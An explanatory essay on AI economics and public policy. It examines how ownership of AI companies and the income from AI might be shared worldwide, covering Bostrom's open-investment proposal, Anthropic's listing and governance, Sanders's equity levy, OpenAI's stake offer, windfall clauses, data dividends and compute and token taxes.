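Bostrom argues that a US national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares it with open investment using the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for company shares today is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be less unequal by this measure.

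Open investment would spread ownership across more countries than a US national project would, but leave more of it with the very rich. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so if they all had equal stakes in a national project, no group making up 1% of humanity could own more than about 24% of it. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its shares. Bostrom doubts that Americans would have equal stakes in a national project, since an agency working in secret might answer to very few people.

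Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, is the closest precedent for shared ownership. Member countries held shares, earned a return on them, and had votes based on how much they invested and used the satellites. In a second chamber, each country had one vote. The United States dominated the organisation at first, but other members gained power over time. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) conclude in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* that countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that the United States and its allies did better this way than they would have if the United States had acted alone. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a rival network, so Intelsat did not have a monopoly.

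Bostrom prefers open investment mainly because private individuals and companies could take part, bringing in more money and more defenders. He concedes that a partnership of governments might look more legitimate and might spare its members from US tax on the profits. An organisation like Intelsat could also give shares to countries that can't pay for them, which a stock exchange doesn't do. One sketch of an AI version would reserve 10% of the shares for countries that keep to its rules, with half of that divided equally among them and half by population.

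Owning shares would not guarantee access to the technology. Bostrom thinks the United States might restrict sales of its best AI for security reasons, even to countries whose citizens owned part of the company. He also expects China to keep building its own AI, though perhaps with less urgency if it stood to profit from American success.

### How close Anthropic's listing comes

According to Bostrom, existing practice already "roughly approximates" his model. He wrote in June 2025 that anyone with access to a stockbroker could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the main chip companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, but large investors from countries friendly to the United States could probably negotiate a purchase. Everyone else had to buy shares in companies that had invested in them, such as Japan's SoftBank.

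Anthropic has since moved closer to the model. It listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors* (Lim, 2026). By the end of the day, the company was worth $1.8 trillion. Small investors in Europe, Australia and Japan could take part in the initial offer, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO* (Law360) reports that the company hired a platform called RetailBook to reach small investors in Britain.

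Still, Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself in the offer, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share. About 15% of the shares on offer went to small investors, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). Small investors, including Americans, therefore got less than 1% of Anthropic in the offer, though anyone with a suitable broker can now buy more from existing owners. A listing also doesn't bind the US government, whose promises to respect foreign owners are a large part of Bostrom's design.

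### Insurance or a transfer

Suppose an outside country earns 100 if AI fails and 60 if it succeeds, because AI would replace some of the work the country sells. The chance of success is one in four, so the country's average income is 90. It can spend 10 on foreign AI shares that pay 40 if AI succeeds and nothing otherwise. The price is fair, since a one-in-four chance of 40 is worth 10 on average.

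If AI fails, the country has 100 − 10, or 90. If AI succeeds, it has 60 − 10 + 40, which is also 90. The shares insure the country against all of its risk, but because it bought them at a fair price, its average income doesn't change.

| What the country does | Income if AI fails | Income if AI succeeds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys no shares | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Buys the shares for 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
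| Buys the same shares for 16 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Receives the same shares as a gift | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Insurance is still worth something, because a given loss hurts more when income is lower. Economists often assume that the same percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. On that assumption, the country's gamble between 100 and 60 is worth the same to it as a guaranteed income of 88. Fair insurance guarantees it 90, a gain of 2. Receiving the shares as a gift would be worth another 10.

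The benefit is much larger for someone who could lose nearly everything. By the same reckoning, a translator whose income would be 100 if AI failed and 5 if it succeeded would be just as satisfied with a guaranteed 47. Fair insurance would guarantee her about 76. But it would cost her almost 24 of the 100 she would earn if AI failed, and she would have to pay before knowing whether she needed it.

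The shares might not sell at a fair price. If their current owners expect to be rich when AI succeeds, an extra dollar in that future means less to them, and they might sell for 8. The country would then have 92 in either case. If enthusiasm for AI or a rush to insure drove the price to 16, the country would have 84. Buying late doesn't work, because the price will rise to 40 once everyone knows the shares will pay that much.

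The example also covers only one year. If AI's success cut the country's income by 40 a year for 20 years, the shares would have to pay 800 in total to make up for it. Ignoring interest, their fair price would be 200, or two full years of income. The country could borrow the 200 and repay 10 a year, but a lender would have to trust it to keep repaying even if AI failed and the shares became worthless.

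Even if a country could afford the shares, they might not pay when it needs them. If AI companies compete as hard as the equal sellers in the example of the Peruvian insurer, AI could replace clerks around the world while earning its developers little. The country would then be left with 50, plus whatever it gained from cheap AI. Spreading the money across all the likely winners, as Bostrom suggests, protects an investor against picking the wrong company, but not against low profits throughout the industry or a winner that never sells shares to the public.

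### Insuring a whole country's income

The economist Robert Shiller proposed a broader kind of insurance in *Macro Markets* (1993). He wanted exchanges to trade long-lived securities that pay out in proportion to a country's national income. A Peruvian pension fund could sell claims on Peru's income and buy claims on other countries' income, so that its members would depend less on Peru's economy.

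For a country worried about AI, one advantage of a claim on American national income over AI shares is that it would pay more if AI made Americans richer, whichever company won and even if competition passed the gains to American customers. But it would be a weaker hedge, because most American income has little to do with AI today. Someone in the United States would also have to promise foreigners part of that income. Markets for such claims have barely developed, although a few governments, including Argentina's and Greece's, have issued securities whose payments depend on GDP.

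Most people's largest asset is their future earnings from work, which they can't sell. *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Worse Than You Think* (1997), by Marianne Baxter and Urban Jermann, found that wages and profits within a country tend to rise and fall together, so a worker who buys domestic shares becomes even more exposed to the home economy. The paper's calculations implied that people should put their savings into foreign shares and even bet against domestic ones. Most investors instead keep much of their money in their own country.

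Later economists disputed how closely wages and profits move together. Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri, in *The International Diversification Puzzle Is Not as Bad as You Think* (2013), argued that domestic shares can be a good hedge for wages. AI that replaces workers could cut wages and raise profits at the same time. A call-centre worker in Manila would then want shares in American AI companies, as Baxter and Jermann's advice to invest abroad implies, but so would one in Ohio, for whom those shares are domestic.

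Both arguments are about exchanging one risk for another. Shiller's securities would let Peruvians sell some of Peru's risk and buy some of America's, and Baxter and Jermann's investors move savings they already have. Neither exchange makes a poor country richer on average, unless the assets it buys are underpriced or it earns a high return for taking on risks that others want to avoid.

### People with nothing to invest

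Bostrom accepts that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but he thinks they would probably have even less under an American state project or a privately held company. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to buy their own.

That reply leaves open who would pay. If the government of Malawi buys shares with its own tax revenue, Malawians are paying for their own insurance. If a foreign charity buys the shares and gives them to Malawians, they receive a transfer from the charity's donors. Donors could make a transfer without open share markets too, but open markets give them a simple way to do it.

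Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that if AI takes most jobs, people who enter the transition with little savings could be unable to support themselves. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* relays an argument that the resulting inequality would be permanent. Once AI did all the work, nobody could rise by getting a better job or founding a company. If AI also gave everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate. If every investment grew a thousandfold, someone who started with nothing would still have nothing, while $100 would become $100,000 and $10,000 would become $10 million.

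Bostrom considers a more hopeful possibility, in which AI creates so much wealth that even a tiny holding is enough to live on. People with no shares might then need only one owner of a vast fortune to give away 0.1% of it. He doesn't rely on this, because growth might fall short, the rich might become less generous, and many people care about how much they have compared with others. The promise of future wealth might also do little to reassure a government that fears being left behind now.

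### Shareholders without control

Under Bostrom's model, foreign shareholders would have at least some say in how a company develops AI. Anthropic's listing shows how small that say can be. The company has five classes of common stock and sells only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each public share has one vote, but a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of all votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

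Shareholders elect three of Anthropic's seven directors. An independent trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its mission, chooses the other four, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). As long as most of the founders agree with one another, the other shareholders cannot elect a director, even if they all vote together.

Bostrom notes that small investors already leave most voting to others. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares this to citizens electing politicians to decide for them. The comparison fits fund managers better than founders, because unhappy savers can switch funds, but shareholders can't vote out Anthropic's founders, however many are unhappy.

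A country that wants shares only as insurance may not mind having no say in the company, but it still depends on whoever decides how much profit reaches shareholders. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, which US law allows to pursue a public mission alongside profit. According to Dina, it recorded a $2 billion charge in the third quarter of 2026 for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. Such spending may do a great deal of good, but it reduces what the shares can pay people who bought them as insurance against losing their jobs to AI.

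### What the early owners keep

By the time the public can buy, much of the gain may have already gone to founders and early investors. Dina reports that Anthropic's founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of shares in the offering, and that Amazon and Google, which invested earlier, stood to gain hundreds of billions. According to Lim, investors who got shares at the offer price of $83 were up 17% by the end of the first day, while those who bought when trading opened, at $111.50, were down 13%.

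One commenter on Bostrom's paper turned down an investment in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, for fear of encouraging a dangerous race. The company's value has since risen about 1,800-fold on paper, though early investors earned less because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. Another rise of that size would take it to $3.2 quadrillion, eight times Davidson's $400 trillion figure for all the world's capital outside a leading AI company. Later buyers can still do well, but they can't get the returns that made the first owners rich.

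The commenter's main complaint was that open investment would unfairly legitimise the fortunes of AI companies' founders and first backers, who in his view have made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replied that markets rarely reward or punish people for their effect on such risks, and that there should be a presumption against taking property from people who followed the existing rules. He said governments could still raise taxes on the largest gains, for example by an extra 10% on those above $1 trillion. But he thought rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and defeat the purpose of the model.

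A tax like this would reduce the early owners' fortunes without necessarily helping other countries. If the United States collected it and spent the money at home, a clerk in Peru would be no better off.

### Profit and safety

Bostrom argues that both AGI Corp and its host government would have to agree before the company released anything, whereas a state project needs only the government's agreement. The need for both to agree could limit shareholders' power to push dangerous systems out too soon, which some critics fear they would do. Shareholders also have to live in the world the company creates, so they have reasons beyond profit to want caution. Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to be cautious because, according to 凤凰网, it protects them from investors' lawsuits when they put safety ahead of profit.

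These protections weaken when companies compete. If one holds back a product it considers harmful, another may sell it. A single company would face less competitive pressure, but it could charge monopoly prices, like the sole seller that took $8.50 of the Peruvian insurer's $9 saving. Outside countries would then have to choose between more caution and cheaper AI. The more they relied on using AI instead of owning it, the more a monopoly would cost them.

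Wide ownership could also make regulation harder. Bostrom wants influential people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist attempts to seize the company. They would also lose money if a government delayed a profitable product for safety reasons, so they might resist that too. A pension fund in Canada or a ministry in Brazil might lobby against rules that would protect people in its own country.

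New money can also speed up AI development. Anthropic's offering gave the company tens of billions of dollars to spend, so a country that mainly fears AI's success would be helping to finance it by buying shares in such an offering. Another commenter suggested that governments buy only existing shares on the stock exchange, so that the money goes to the previous owners. This would reduce the effect but not remove it, because steady buying raises the share price, which lets the company raise more money the next time it sells new shares.

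## Public funds that take shares in AI companies, and whom they would pay

People who can't afford shares in AI companies could still own some if a government made the companies hand them over, or if the companies gave them away. In the summer of 2026, a US senator proposed the first and OpenAI discussed the second. Both plans would pay only Americans. A few older, less developed schemes would pay people everywhere.

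### Half of every large AI company

US Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18, 2026. It would make large AI companies give half of their stock to a fund in the US Treasury. The bill covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or AI models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. That includes chip designers and cloud companies as well as model developers. A company with other lines of business, such as Amazon with its online store, would have 90 days to split off its AI business, and the fund would take half of that business.

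The bill's definition has no nationality test. Sanders describes his targets as the largest AI companies in America. A foreign company with no American business could probably ignore the levy, but a foreign chipmaker's American subsidiary would apparently have to pay it. An American company would also struggle to avoid the levy by moving its legal home abroad, because US tax law would usually still treat it as American.

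Companies would have to pay the tax in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*, which opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 for the fund, giving it half of the 200, instead of transferring 50 existing shares. A company that paid too little would owe 60% instead of 50%. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax.

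Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commissioners could block any decision that needed a majority but couldn't pass one alone. The fund would receive half of every class of stock, so at Anthropic it would presumably get a share matching the founders' special share, and the founders would lose their majority. The commissioners would also choose as many directors as the fund's shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

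Each year, Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value on payments to "the American people" and on health care, education and housing in the United States. Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that this would start at more than $1,000 a person.

It is unclear where the cash would come from. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, and the bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so most of the money would have to come from dividends. Because the fund would own only half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Companies that still spend everything they earn on chips, or that make a loss as Anthropic did in the third quarter, could not pay nearly that much.

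The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

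### OpenAI's 5%

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas it published in 2026. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI, including people who own no shares. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* discusses the proposal.

In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its equity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that every leading American AI company contribute the same share. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The proposed fund would pay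 American citizens directly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) adds that the shares might go into "Trump accounts", a government investment scheme for American children.

This plan is much smaller than Sanders's. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each American would get about $6 a year from OpenAI's gift. Adding 5% of Anthropic, at its first-day value of $1.8 trillion, would raise that by about $13.

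Nothing public appears to have come of the offer so far. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), an analysis for large investors, found no sign in July that other AI companies had agreed to take part, and cited a report that Anthropic and the government had not discussed a stake. The Congressional Research Service noted in late August that nobody had published details of the White House's talks with the industry as of July. A deal might require an act of Congress.

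Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains from AI. Guests on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised other possible motives, such as winning over the public, befriending President Trump or securing government contracts. These motives would also explain why the offer went to only one country. The US government can delay OpenAI's models and buy its services, so its goodwill is worth billions to the company, while Malawi's is worth very little.

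### What new shares do to foreign owners

Both plans would affect people abroad who already own shares. Suppose a Canadian pension fund holds 2 of the 100 shares in an AI company worth $1 trillion.

| | No public fund | Fund gets 5% | Fund gets 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares issued to the public fund | 0 | 5.3 | 100 |
| Total shares | 100 | 105.3 | 200 |
| The pension fund's part of the company | 2% | 1.9% | 1% |
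| Value of that part | $20 billion | $19 billion | $10 billion |

The company receives nothing for the new shares, so it is worth no more than before, and whatever the Canadian pensioners lose goes to the American public. The pensioners would also have half as much say in how the company is run. If OpenAI's founders or employees gave up some of their own shares instead, other investors would lose nothing. A cash tax on profits would also cost foreign shareholders money, but they would keep the same percentage of the company.

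A levy of this size could change a country's finances. In the earlier example of an outside country with a 5% stake in an AI company, the levy would cut the value of the stake from 400 to 200 and the dividends from 20 a year to 10. The country's net international investment position would go from plus 100 to minus 100.

Sanders presents the levy as a way to spread wealth more widely. It would do so among Americans, but it would also shift wealth from other countries to the United States. If foreigners owned 20% of the companies before the levy, they would own 10% afterwards, and Americans' combined share would rise from 80% to 90%.

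Foreigners who bought shares after the levy would pay a price that already reflected it, but they would still face the rule on later share issues, which would make raising money expensive for companies. If a company worth $200 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells new shares for $10 billion, the fund gets the same number of shares free, worth another $10 billion. The company is now worth $210 billion, so the shares that existed before the sale are worth $190 billion. Private shareholders own half of those, so they lose $5 billion when the company raises $10 billion. Companies would probably borrow more or expand more slowly.

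The American Action Forum warns that the bill would slow innovation, mostly because it expects political interference in boardrooms. Higher fundraising costs are a more concrete reason to expect slower innovation, since AI companies need to raise so much money.

The levy also conflicts with Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership, under which the US government would promise not to impose such a levy. Foreigners would have less reason to buy shares if they thought a bill like Sanders's might pass.

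### A promise to share a windfall

The best-known scheme for sharing AI profits worldwide is the *windfall clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The money would go to benefit humanity broadly. A company would give away a larger fraction of its profits as they grew relative to world economic output.

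Suppose a company promises to pay out none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits above that. If world output is $120 trillion, the thresholds are $120 billion and $1.2 trillion. A company with profits of $100 billion would owe nothing. One with profits of $3 trillion would owe $10.8 billion on profits between the two thresholds and $360 billion on profits above the second, a total of about $371 billion. Divided equally among everyone in the world, that is about $45 each.

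Asking for the promise early makes sense because it costs companies little while nobody knows which of them will make huge profits. A company with a one in a thousand chance of earning $3 trillion in a year would give up $371 million on average, and it may gain goodwill from governments, staff and customers. A company already earning $3 trillion would give up $371 billion.

The clause binds only companies that sign it, so the windfall could go to a company that didn't, or to the firms that supply its chips. If a dozen AI companies each earned $100 billion, none would owe anything on this schedule, even though their combined earnings would equal 1% of world output. A company could also keep its recorded profit low by spending more on research and salaries.

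A stake in the company avoids some of these problems. It gains value as soon as investors expect profits, no matter how many companies share those profits, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. But a fund that holds only shares has no cash to give people until it receives dividends or sells some of its shares.

### Paying for the world's data

The opening section of Sanders's bill describes AI as a product of "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations, and concludes that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". But the bill directs the money to Americans. If using people's work without permission creates a debt, AI companies owe it to a Kenyan journalist or a Brazilian programmer as much as to an American one.

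*Data dividends* are payments to the public for the data that companies use to build their products. Nick Vincent, who studies them, proposes a version that could benefit people worldwide in *AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (2026). He presumes that a highly capable AI model owes much of its value to data that people everywhere created, such as Wikipedia, open-source code and public posts. The company would pay tax on the profits attributable to that data unless it could show that the model's abilities came from data it had licensed or otherwise acquired fairly. Companies would need to provide more evidence for more capable models.

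For example, a company might earn $10 billion a year from a model beyond an ordinary return, and the tax authority might presume that half this amount came from common data. The company would then pay tax on $5 billion. If it proved it had licensed half the data that mattered, it would pay tax on $2.5 billion. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and tax authorities would set the rules. Vincent calls the 50% a placeholder, and no one could defend a more exact figure until researchers got much better at tracing a model's abilities to particular data.

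Vincent finds a single global fund "morally attractive" because the data come from all over the world. But he thinks it is more realistic for countries or regions to collect the money in their own funds, then share some of it through a treaty or an agreement among a group of countries.

Much of the web's text is in English, so distributing the money in proportion to the data people contributed would mostly reward those in rich countries. A Malawian farmer who has never posted anything online would get nothing. Vincent would pay out in broad, simple ways, such as by funding public goods, without valuing each person's data. That is more practical and probably fairer, though it gives up paying people for what they contributed.

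Vincent's tax is also designed to shrink as companies license more data. They would buy much of it from publishers and websites with large collections, many of them in rich countries. Vincent hopes that groups of data creators could bargain for a share of these payments, but a country whose people have little data to license could receive little from the public fund before it shrinks.

### Americans or everyone

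If the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for were split among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43, instead of each American getting $1,000. In Coefficient Giving's example, $43 is about 2% of income for a worker in Lilongwe who earns $2,000 a year, while $1,000 is about 1.5% for a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000. A global payment would therefore do at least as much for a poor worker as a national one would for an American worker, and it would reach 24 times as many people.

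There are arguments for paying only Americans, though where the data came from isn't one of them. American taxpayers fund much of the research and legal system that AI companies depend on, and they live near the data centres. The US government can collect the shares, already has ways to pay its citizens, and answers to them if the money goes missing. No world body has the power to tax, and many of the people who most need the money have no bank account or reliable identity papers.

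Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to even a national fund. As Maureen Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, he points out that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The US government owns neither the AI companies nor most of what they trained on. This is a good objection to comparing AI with oil, but governments routinely tax things they have never owned.

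A national fund could also send part of its income abroad. If it set aside a tenth of the $350 billion for the world's poorest billion people, they would get $35 each, and each American would give up about $100.

Countries that got nothing from an American fund could set up their own, but they would have less to put in it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), survey ways to share income once machines do most work. They favour policies that spread the income from capital, including *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a holding of productive assets. Their model treats foreign-owned capital and AI separately, because the income from these leaves the country.

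Suppose a country produces 100, of which 10 goes to wages and 90 to the owners of capital and AI, and foreigners own two-thirds of that capital and AI. Residents then receive 40. The government could share that 40 much more evenly by giving every resident an equal part of the domestically owned third, but the other 60 would still go abroad unless the government taxed the foreign owners or took some of their property. The world as a whole has no foreign owners, so a global fund could in principle cover all capital and AI. Growiec and colleagues add that inequality among a lagging country's residents is the same whether the income they don't receive goes to foreigners or to AI systems that nobody controls.

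### Who would make an American company pay foreigners

A company that had promised its profits to the world might refuse to pay once it had them, and it would probably take an American court to enforce the contract. The US government would have little reason to help. If the company could deduct the $371 billion from its taxable profits, the Treasury would lose up to $78 billion in tax at the current rate of 21%. American voters might also ask why the rest of the money was going abroad while people at home were losing their jobs, and Congress could pass a law to keep it in the country.

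A national fund would give the government even more reason to protect AI profits. If an American public fund owned half of every company selling AI to the Peruvian insurer, it would earn $4.25 per claim from a single seller, but only 5 cents if several sellers competed. Each American's yearly payment would then depend on AI staying expensive for customers in countries like Peru. Universal Asset Owners expects such a dividend to create a group of voters who want AI companies to be profitable. Those voters might oppose free models, foreign taxes on AI and action against monopolies.

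Sanders's bill tries to limit this by requiring the commissioners to pursue fair competition, among other goals, and barring them from using their votes to coordinate competing companies. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce these rules when the fund's directors on every board have the same instructions. In any case, the commissioners don't set trade policy, so a president who wanted a larger dividend could press other countries to drop their taxes on American AI without using the fund's votes.

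No frontier AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause or made any other binding promise to share its profits with people in other countries. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement that capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and promised anything beyond that to the non-profit that controlled it, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it dropped the caps and instead gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The non-profit can spend money from those shares anywhere in the world, but nobody outside the United States has a right to any of it.

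## Taxing compute and tokens, and which country may collect

Governments can also claim part of AI income without owning shares, by taxing either the machines that run AI or the services people buy. The choice affects which governments get the money. Countries that host the machines, chiefly the United States, collect a tax on machines, while any country with customers can collect a tax on services.

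Interest in such taxes has grown because governments depend so heavily on taxing work. About three-quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*. The technical paper behind that article, also by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), gives a formula for the most a government could raise this way:

Maximum labour tax revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

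Here α is capital's share of output, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a government can raise at most 46% of output by taxing labour when α is 40%, but less than 10% when α is 90%. A smaller percentage of a much larger economy could still bring in more money, though more people would need support.

### Taxing the machines or what they produce

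A *compute tax* falls on AI hardware and data centres, or on the calculation they perform. A *token tax* falls on the amount of AI output sold or used. Korinek and Lockwood treat a tax on chips and data centres as a tax on a stock of capital, and a token tax as a tax on a flow of services.

Who bears a tax on the stock of data centres depends on how long investors have had to react. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion, and investors will build one only if it earns $100 million a year after running costs and wear. The government then introduces a yearly tax of 2% of its value, or $20 million. Owners of existing data centres can't recover what they spent building them, so they bear the tax at first. But nobody will build another until each data centre can collect an extra $20 million a year in rent, so over time customers bear the tax through higher rents. If customers can rent the same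 computing in a country without the tax, rents won't rise and investors will build there instead. The loss then falls on people who can't move as easily, such as local landowners and construction workers.

A tax on the flow avoids much of this if it applies only to people who buy AI for their own use. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt sales to businesses, because taxing what companies use in production pushes them towards less efficient methods. For example, AI might check a batch of invoices for $10 and an older program for $10.50. A 10% tax raises the price of AI to $11, so the firm switches back to the older program. The government collects nothing, and the work costs 50 cents more. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax today to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

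They see a larger role for compute taxes later, if AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything they earn, leaving few wages and little consumption to tax. Korinek has also argued with Joseph Stiglitz that if compensating displaced workers is costly, a government may do better to tax the technology that replaces them. Companies would then put more effort into tools that make workers more productive. This would stop working once AI had made most labour nearly worthless. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which would owe some of these taxes.)

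### Four American taxes on AI

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from water fees to a tax on robotaxis. Four of these options come closest to specific rules.

| Tax | What it applies to | Rate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's excise | Receipts of data centre operators | "Low single-digit" percentage | Draft text published in October 2026 |
| Casar's token tax | Value of tokens or revenue from AI | 2% or 3% to start, whichever yields more | Introduced in the House in August 2026 |
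| Salinas's electricity tax | Electricity used by data centres | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Introduced in the House in August 2026 |
| Virginia's surtax | Electricity used by data centres | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, up to $600 million a year in total | Approved in June 2026 for two years |

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* sets out a plan by Ron Wyden of Oregon, the committee's senior Democrat, to tax the receipts of data centres in the United States and end several tax breaks for new ones. All but the largest operators would be exempt on the part of a data centre that dates from before 2024. For example, if $1 million of the equipment dates from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, their tax would fall by 20%.

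A company like Google can run its own AI in its own data centre, so there is no sale to tax. Wyden's staff would therefore estimate minimum receipts as the data centre's costs plus a typical profit. If those costs were $100 million a year and the markup 15%, the owner would pay tax on at least $115 million, even if it recorded an internal charge of only $60 million. The rule would cover operators with, for example, more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and data centres that mainly serve a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services.

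Wyden released draft legislation on October 23, along with a separate bill to expand unemployment insurance and support workers displaced by AI, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supports the excise and suggests adding a tax on energy use. That tax could be lower for operators that help cut household electricity rates.

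A bill from Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as unemployment rises above that. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and childcare. A company that downloads an open-weight model and uses it to cut its workforce costs would also pay the tax (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*).

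Casar said in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that using two measures would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, the token measure yields more than the revenue measure only if a company's tokens are worth over one and a half times its AI revenue. For a company that sells its tokens at full price, Casar's token tax is therefore in effect a 3% revenue tax. Anthropic would have owed about $510 million on its third-quarter revenue if all of it counted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

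The electricity taxes are simpler, because a meter already records what a data centre uses. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Oregon Democrat Andrea Salinas, would tax facilities with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. A facility drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $8.8 million a year. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, to be split equally among funds for conservation, housing, toxic waste, highways and energy technology.

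Only Virginia has enacted such a tax. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the surtax as close to what industry lobbyists had asked for, since the state also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment until 2035. The exemption costs the state roughly three times as much as the surtax can raise.

### What a tax on receipts takes from profit

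Wyden's excise and Casar's tax would apply even to a company that made no profit. If the company can't raise its prices, the effect depends on its profit margin:

Share of profit taken = tax rate on receipts ÷ profit margin

At a 10% margin, a company with receipts of $100 makes a profit of $10, so a 3% tax on receipts takes 30% of its profit. At a 3% margin, the same tax takes all of the profit. A company that makes a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, would lose more.

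Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, applies a 3% tax on revenue to a typical $1 billion data centre with revenue of $220 million and a 15% margin. Michel works at the Cato Institute, and the 3% rate is his assumption rather than Wyden's. The tax would be $6.6 million, a fifth of the $33 million profit. Existing taxes take from 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California, where the new tax would leave no profit. At a 10% margin, total taxes would exceed profit in four of the 12 places he considers.

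These rates assume that the owner pays the whole tax. If all competing data centres owed it, they could keep their profits by raising prices about 3%, and AI companies and their customers would pay instead. If customers had alternatives abroad, data centres couldn't raise prices, and the least profitable ones would close or never open, because few owners would give up their entire profit for years.

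Michel would rather wait until AI companies make profits and tax those, as income tax already does. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, also prefers taxing profits. Ramzanali replies that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The government may recover some of that money, because a company that deducts the full cost of a data centre in its first year has less to deduct later and pays more tax once its construction slows.

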